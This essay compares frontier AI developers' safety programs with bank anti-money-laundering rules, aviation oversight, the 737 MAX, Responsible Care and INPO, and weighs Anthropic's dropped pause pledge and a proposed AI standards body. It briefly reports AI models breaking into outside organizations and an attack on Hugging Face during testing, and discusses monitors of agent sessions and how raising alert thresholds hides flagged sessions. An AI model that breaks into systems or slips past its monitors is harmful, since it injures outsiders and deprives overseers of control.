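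Aviation is a more useful model for learning from mistakes. Part 5 of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulations requires airlines to run a safety management system, an organized way of finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the fixes work. An airline must train staff with duties under the system until they are competent, and give employees a confidential way to report hazards. It must also name an "accountable executive," who controls the money and staff and has final responsibility for safety. In 2024, the FAA extended the rule to aircraft manufacturers and gave them time to comply.

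An accountable executive has the authority to fix problems that a separate safety officer can only report. If the monitoring team is too small, for example, the officer can warn about it, but the executive can hire more people and is responsible for failing to. At an AI developer, the accountable executive would normally be the chief executive, with the safety officer as an independent check.

Aviation training is useful partly because instructors have many real cases to teach from. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. AI developers could pool reports of their near misses in a similar way, but their lawyers would worry about handing evidence to prosecutors, and only lawmakers could offer protection like the FAA's.

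### Audit: independent testing in banks

The rules for testing banks' anti-money-laundering programs may soon change. In April 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed a broad revision, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), which still described the agencies' rules as proposals in late October.

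A bank's own staff could still do the testing, but Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that the proposal would generally exclude the compliance officer and anyone who reports to that officer. Testers would use objective criteria to assess whether the bank had effectively established, implemented and resourced its program.

AI developers could adopt these terms now. Their auditors could check, for example, whether a team of five is doing work that the plan assigned to ten.

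FinCEN also distinguishes between establishing a program and carrying it out. Once a bank had properly established a program, only significant or systemic failures to implement it would justify major enforcement action. FinCEN says this would not allow banks to run "paper programs." If a bank's own tests showed that a new type of customer was high-risk and the bank kept treating those customers as low-risk, its program would not be reasonably designed.

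Another part of the proposal would transfer badly. FinCEN wants auditors and examiners not to "substitute their subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable, risk-based decisions, according to Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*. Banks know their customers better than examiners do, and police and other banks come across suspicious money that a bank has missed. If an AI developer underestimates how much its model would help a bioterrorist, nobody may find out until an attack. Auditors at AI developers therefore need more freedom to challenge judgments than FinCEN would give auditors at banks.

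Bank auditors also know that government examiners may later review the same records, but no American agency regularly repeats the work of an AI developer's auditors.

### TD Bank and Bank of America

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program and to launder money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports over $1.8 billion in penalties in the Justice Department's case. Penalties across four agencies totaled $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering*.

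TD Bank had policies, a monitoring program and internal auditors. But from January 2014 to October 2023, senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm," under which the bank's budget was not to increase from year to year despite its profits, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement's account of the agreed statement of facts. Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors raised concerns about its transaction monitoring. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that the monitoring nevertheless remained "effectively static" and that the bank postponed or canceled projects to improve it.

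A checklist that asked whether the bank had internal auditors would have given it credit for people whose warnings management did not act on.

A flat budget does more damage the faster a business grows. If a bank's transactions grew by 10% a year for nine years while its compliance budget stayed the same, spending per transaction would fall by about 58% (1 − 1/1.1⁹). Gomez and colleagues cite growth in AI training compute of four to five times a year, which would reduce a flat safety budget's spending per unit of compute by at least 75% in one year. Risk doesn't rise in exact proportion to compute, but an AI developer has less time than a bank before a flat budget becomes inadequate.

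Setting the monitoring budget as a share of computing power would avoid this problem, because the budget would grow with the training runs. The share might be about 20%, which is Constantin's figure for monitoring Astra.

In October 2026, regulators announced penalties against Bank of America for a similar failure. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $750 million, the agency's largest such penalty ever. FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion but agreed to count the OCC payment towards it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties*.

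The OCC found fault with all four elements of Bank of America's compliance program. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the bank's monitoring system did not properly cover trillions of dollars in transactions, its compliance officer and staff lacked sufficient skills, it had not properly trained key people, and its auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. The bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators.

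The trouble arose partly because management focused on staffing rather than on fixing the gaps. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) describes how the bank's own validation reports repeatedly found badly set risk weights. In 2021 the bank lowered the weights overall and presented the change as "case load reduction." When it eventually made the monitoring more sensitive, it expected to have twice as many investigations and to need roughly 750 more people.

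An AI developer could easily do the same. Suppose its monitors flag 1,000 agent sessions a day and staff can review only 500. Raising the alert threshold, the score at which a monitor flags a session, would clear the backlog without making any agent safer. An auditor should therefore ask why the company chose its threshold and review a sample of sessions just below it to see what the monitors miss.

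Legal 500 also recommends that a bank treat a high share of cases first raised by outsiders as a sign that its own monitoring is inadequate. AI developers could start publishing this figure now. A developer would find it difficult to improve the figure by rewriting a policy, but could make it look better by failing to record outsiders' reports.

These cases also show the limits of what a regulator can do. TD Bank's failings lasted almost ten years. Bank of America was still failing to pass on potentially suspicious activity more than a year after the OCC ordered it to fix its program. But regulators could eventually impose consequences the banks could not ignore. White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea* lists caps on TD Bank's assets and limits on its expansion, as well as the fines.

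Regulators can also order a company to search for what it missed. When FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, the settlement required a review of past transactions and an independent review of the company's anti-money-laundering program, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). OpenAI's search of its old records for incidents involving its agents is similar, but OpenAI can decide for itself when to stop.

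### Boeing's 737 MAX

Frontier developers test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough. Boeing employees did much the same for the 737 MAX, under authority delegated by the FAA. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing selected these employees under FAA oversight, and they worked for Boeing managers.

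The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not learn how much the software had changed. In both crashes, false sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control.

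A 2020 investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

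The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while American air travel became very safe, so delegation alone doesn't explain the disaster. Boeing's managers had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s, because airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training. The FAA depended for information on authorized employees whose careers depended on those managers.

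The safety staff at an AI developer are in a weaker position because they have no agency like the FAA to report to. Developers could still copy part of the remedy by naming the people who sign off on safety tests, giving them direct access to a board committee and outside evaluators, and requiring a new signature after any significant change to the model. The last rule addresses the weakness seen at Boeing, where the software grew after its early safety analysis.

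The rest of the remedy depended on a regulator. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA also grounded the MAX for 20 months. An AI developer can withdraw its own model, but no American agency has a comparably clear legal power to order a withdrawal.

### Is AI too new for compliance methods?

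Compliance programs work best against dangers that people already understand, but an AI developer may not know what its next model can do until after training. A company could therefore pass every audit and still miss a serious danger. Compliance work could even make things worse by moving scarce experts from studying new dangers to documenting old ones.

The National Law Review argues in partial reply that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may remain useful much longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. FinCEN's proposal shows how such a duty can keep up with new threats, since money launderers also change their methods. A bank would have to update its risk assessment promptly once it knew, or had reason to know, of a significant change in its risks. If the bank failed to update a once-adequate program, FinCEN could treat it as having failed to establish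 an effective one.

The failures of 2026 support this reply. Neither acting on the early warnings at OpenAI nor noticing the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters would have required a new science of AI, and bankers would recognize both failures. But ordinary failures are easier to notice, so the record may omit the unfamiliar dangers that the skeptics have in mind.

Because frontier AI is new, there is good reason to doubt the content of its capability thresholds and technical audits. Nobody can certify a test for an ability that nobody yet understands. But that novelty does not justify denying a safety officer access to the board or letting untrained staff handle model weights.

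### How each element transfers

| Element | Regulated model | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Biosafety levels and pathogen rules | With changes | Developers can write countable security requirements, but lack agreed measures of dangerous capability |
| Advance approval of dangerous work | Laboratory registration | Depends on a regulator | Somebody outside the company must have the legal power to refuse |
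| Officer's reporting line and pay | Bank chief risk officer | Now | A board can adopt both rules itself |
| Protection when an officer is dismissed | Responsible Official | Depends on a regulator | No agency approves the replacement; a public announcement would be a partial substitute |
| Training and drills | Pathogen rules | Now | Companies control access to their systems and can withhold it from untrained staff |
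| Learning from near misses | Aviation safety management | With changes | Developers can share cases, but only lawmakers can protect those who report them |
| Internal testing of procedures | Independent testing in banks | Now | Testers need records and independence from the safety officer, not rare technical skills |
| Internal testing of risk judgments | Independent testing in banks | With changes | Auditors need experts and more freedom to challenge management than FinCEN proposes for banks |
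| Checks on the auditors | Bank examiners | Depends on a regulator | No public body regularly repeats the auditors' work |
| Company staff who certify the product | FAA delegation | Depends on a regulator | Developers can protect these staff, but no agency supervises them or can ground the product |

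## What happens to a program when no regulator enforces it?

California can impose modest fines on frontier developers, but no regulator in the United States supervises them the way regulators supervise banks, laboratories and aircraft makers. Chemical makers and nuclear operators each tried to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

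Like many AI safety frameworks, the codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own targets and could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

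King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted 120 units when similar plants emitted 100 counted as dirty, however large it was. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

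Members polluted more than comparable firms when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the members' falling emissions might have credited the program.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that they did not improve faster. When King and Lenox used a method that effectively compares each firm with itself before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Membership grew only from 130 firms to 160, so the method had few such comparisons to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, making them look dirtier at the start.

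King and Lenox think weak enforcement let careless firms use membership as a "smoke screen." A dirty firm could join, look like a clean one to outsiders, and face less pressure to improve.

In 2002, a Responsible Care executive told Duke University's student newspaper that a new management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, the industry also required members to get certified by a third party. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities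 over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

A study of this size could miss a small effect, so these results don't prove that certification did nothing. But they are a warning for AI developers, who have promised to hire outside auditors but haven't agreed on what happens to a company that fails an audit.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). One more accident might have closed every plant in the country. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, takes its title from a remark by the chief executive of Detroit Edison that each license holder was a hostage of all the others.

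The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes how it worked around 2010:

- **Inspection.** A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years and spent two weeks there. Some were permanent staff and others worked at rival plants, but none came from the company under inspection.
- **Ratings.** INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president showed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.
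- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for better ones. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover.
- **A regulator in the background.** INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC could close them.

*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive from Rees's book who thought the nuclear executives' annual meeting worked through pride, since "none of us want to be viewed as a poor performer." Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because chemical executives also met often and put pressure on companies that fell behind. But they relied on what each company reported about itself, while the nuclear executives had seen an inspector's grade.

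The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure without the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. The NRC then ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

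Rees also found a drawback to publicity. At first, INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, and its staff softened the wording because chief executives were nervous about who might read them. It later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive says this made discussions franker. But it also kept the public from seeing which plants were dangerous.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker in one way than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every American nuclear operator joined INPO and nobody can compare members with non-members. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of unplanned shutdowns fell after 1979, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. But the NRC changed its oversight in the same years, and a few experienced companies later took over many of the plants. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit,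 though it is hard to say how much.

### How AI differs

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors from outside the company | Each company, plus outsiders it invites |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | Chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC | The public, after redactions |
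| Worst penalty | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Shutdown by the NRC | Lawsuits and modest fines |
| Competition | Ordinary | Limited by regulation of prices | Intense |

AI resembles nuclear power in having only a few leading companies, which makes it easier for them to agree and to notice who is cheating. It is closer to the chemical industry in most other ways. Competition may be the most important difference from nuclear power. Neighboring nuclear utilities rarely competed for customers, so an operator lost nothing by helping another with its safety problems, but an AI developer that shares its methods may be helping a rival overtake it.

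The developers also don't seem to think that an accident at one company would hurt the others. After the attack on Hugging Face, a rival could hope to win OpenAI's customers. Their view might change if one company's accident led Congress to restrict them all.

King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs use pressure from governments or campaign groups to discipline members, and have somebody impartial evaluate compliance. The National Commission gives an example of a program with neither. In 2004, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. In 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the scheme and called it "fundamentally flawed."

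Even INPO may soon lose some of its regulatory support. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable where participants warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. If the NRC grows weaker, INPO's record over the next few years will show more clearly how much it depended on the NRC.

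### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Competition is also the reason Anthropic gave in February 2026 for dropping its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund describe it, the argument has these steps:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the frontier developers do.
2. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards and its rivals did not, it would fall behind.
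3. Less responsible developers could then take the lead.
4. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
5. Pausing alone could therefore make the world less safe, so Anthropic should not promise to do it.

How far Anthropic would fall behind depends on how long it paused. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training briefly in the summer of 2026 and still announced new models in September. But a pause under the old pledge could have lasted much longer, because some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for future models would have to stop governments from stealing the weights, and the company now thinks it can't afford to build those alone.

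Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe also depends on how much of the paused work rivals take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic does 30% of all frontier development and that its work is a third as dangerous as its rivals'. If we count Anthropic's danger per unit of work as 1 and its rivals' as 3, the total is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. If Anthropic pauses, the total rises to 3 if rivals take over all of its work, stays at 2.4 if they take over a third, and falls to 2.1 if they take over none. In general, a pause reduces the danger if the share of the paused work that rivals take over is smaller than the ratio of Anthropic's danger per unit of work to theirs.

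The argument against pausing is strong only if Anthropic is much safer than its rivals. If it is 90% as dangerous as they are, a pause would help unless they took over more than 90% of its work. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations in 2026, which makes it harder to assume that the company is several times safer than the others. The calculation leaves out the value of Anthropic's safety research, which favors continuing, and the effect of a pause on everyone else, which may favor stopping. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have pushed others to act.

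A more basic objection is that a promise that gives way to competition isn't much of a constraint, because competition is the main reason a company would want to break it. If every developer follows Anthropic's reasoning, they will all keep developing, even if each would prefer that everybody stopped.

Anthropic can reply that the old promise had the same weakness. The first version of its policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further and allowed weaker safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic promised in that case to put significant effort into persuading the U.S. government to act. Still, Anthropic would probably make fewer exceptions under the old policy, which started from strong safeguards and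 required it to justify lowering them in public. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's other argument was that the pledge gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced a pause. This fits what happened in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It might have been slower to announce this if that had meant stopping work. But such an admission is also less useful if it leads to so little action.

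Some commitments remain whatever rivals do, including the ASL-3 protections and the Risk Reports. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are clearly more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. The two conditional promises to delay, described earlier, also remain.

Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. These would be a small burden even if no rival copied them, so the collective-action argument doesn't justify leaving them out. Williams and Freund also point out that a company with a collective-action problem should be asking for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. Anthropic has since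 pushed harder for regulation, most recently through Amodei's proposals for legislation.

### Who else can punish a developer?

**Public grades** can embarrass a company that misses its goals. Anthropic grades itself on its safety roadmap, and the Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, but the institute's poor marks did not stop the largest developers from weakening key promises. INPO's grades came from people who had spent two weeks inside the plant, and a bad grade cost money. A company that grades itself and must publish its failures also has a reason to describe them mildly, a problem Rees found in INPO's early reports.

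**Employees** can refuse dangerous work, resign or warn the public. They have power because they are hard to replace, but they don't always use it to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, pressure from staff helped bring him back. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 embarrassed the company with their letter, but only after losing their jobs.

**Customers** can leave a developer whose model harms them, but they have much less reason to leave when it harms someone else. The victims of the 2026 break-ins were mostly outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, and the published accounts don't mention any large customer leaving. A bank or hospital could require an independent audit in its contract with a developer, so that bad findings could cost the developer money.

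**Insurers** can charge a poorly run developer more or refuse to cover it. They strongly influenced nuclear operators, but mainly because a badly run reactor is likely to damage itself. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer covers the owners' losses at the site, while a federal law limits what the owners owe the public. If a model helped a terrorist make a weapon, the developer's own property would be unharmed, so such a policy would pay nothing and the insurer would have no financial reason to press for safety. Insurance against harm to other people would fit better, but insurers have little data to price it with, and a catastrophe could bankrupt them. No AI insurer seems to inspect developers and set premiums the way the nuclear one does.

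**Investors** can sell their shares, vote against directors or sue over misleading statements. Lawsuits may become more important for Anthropic, since it has begun describing its capability thresholds to the SEC as well as on its website. Votes will probably matter less, because its founders expect to keep a majority on certain questions. Investors also profit from a successful launch while other people bear much of the risk. No investor is publicly known to have penalized a frontier developer for breaking a safety promise.

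The federal government has applied some pressure without setting up a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoting a White House statement, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company misses its commitments, but the reported terms include no penalty.

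### A standards body for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body closer to INPO. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body that would get most of its money from AI companies and have independent technical experts on its board. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

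The body could therefore impose almost no penalties in its first stage, though a developer that stayed away would lose some prestige. In the second stage, the body could keep a model out of the American market, a stronger penalty than any of the substitutes above can impose. But only the government could make passing the tests compulsory, so the proposal would eventually require a regulator.

Amodei wants to skip the voluntary stage and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), prefers a federal agency, modeled on the one for aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis's approach would give testers time to check that their tests work before a wrong result could keep a safe model off the market. But it would also include a period in which the most careless developer could decline to take part, which Amodei's approach would avoid. Responsible Care is evidence for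 Amodei's approach on this point, because its members accepted a voluntary code and then improved no faster than nonmembers.

Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, but it would need legal backing. King and Lenox note that American antitrust law often limits how far companies can penalize each other for breaking a collective agreement.

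Hassabis' idea was popular at first. *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) reports that Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it. Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), but it does not yet exist. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the effort then lost momentum, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

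If the body Hassabis proposes is created, it will mostly test models. INPO's inspectors also looked at managers, training and whether a plant fixed its known problems. Hassabis would only encourage developers to vet key staff and fund safety research properly. A test shortly before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.
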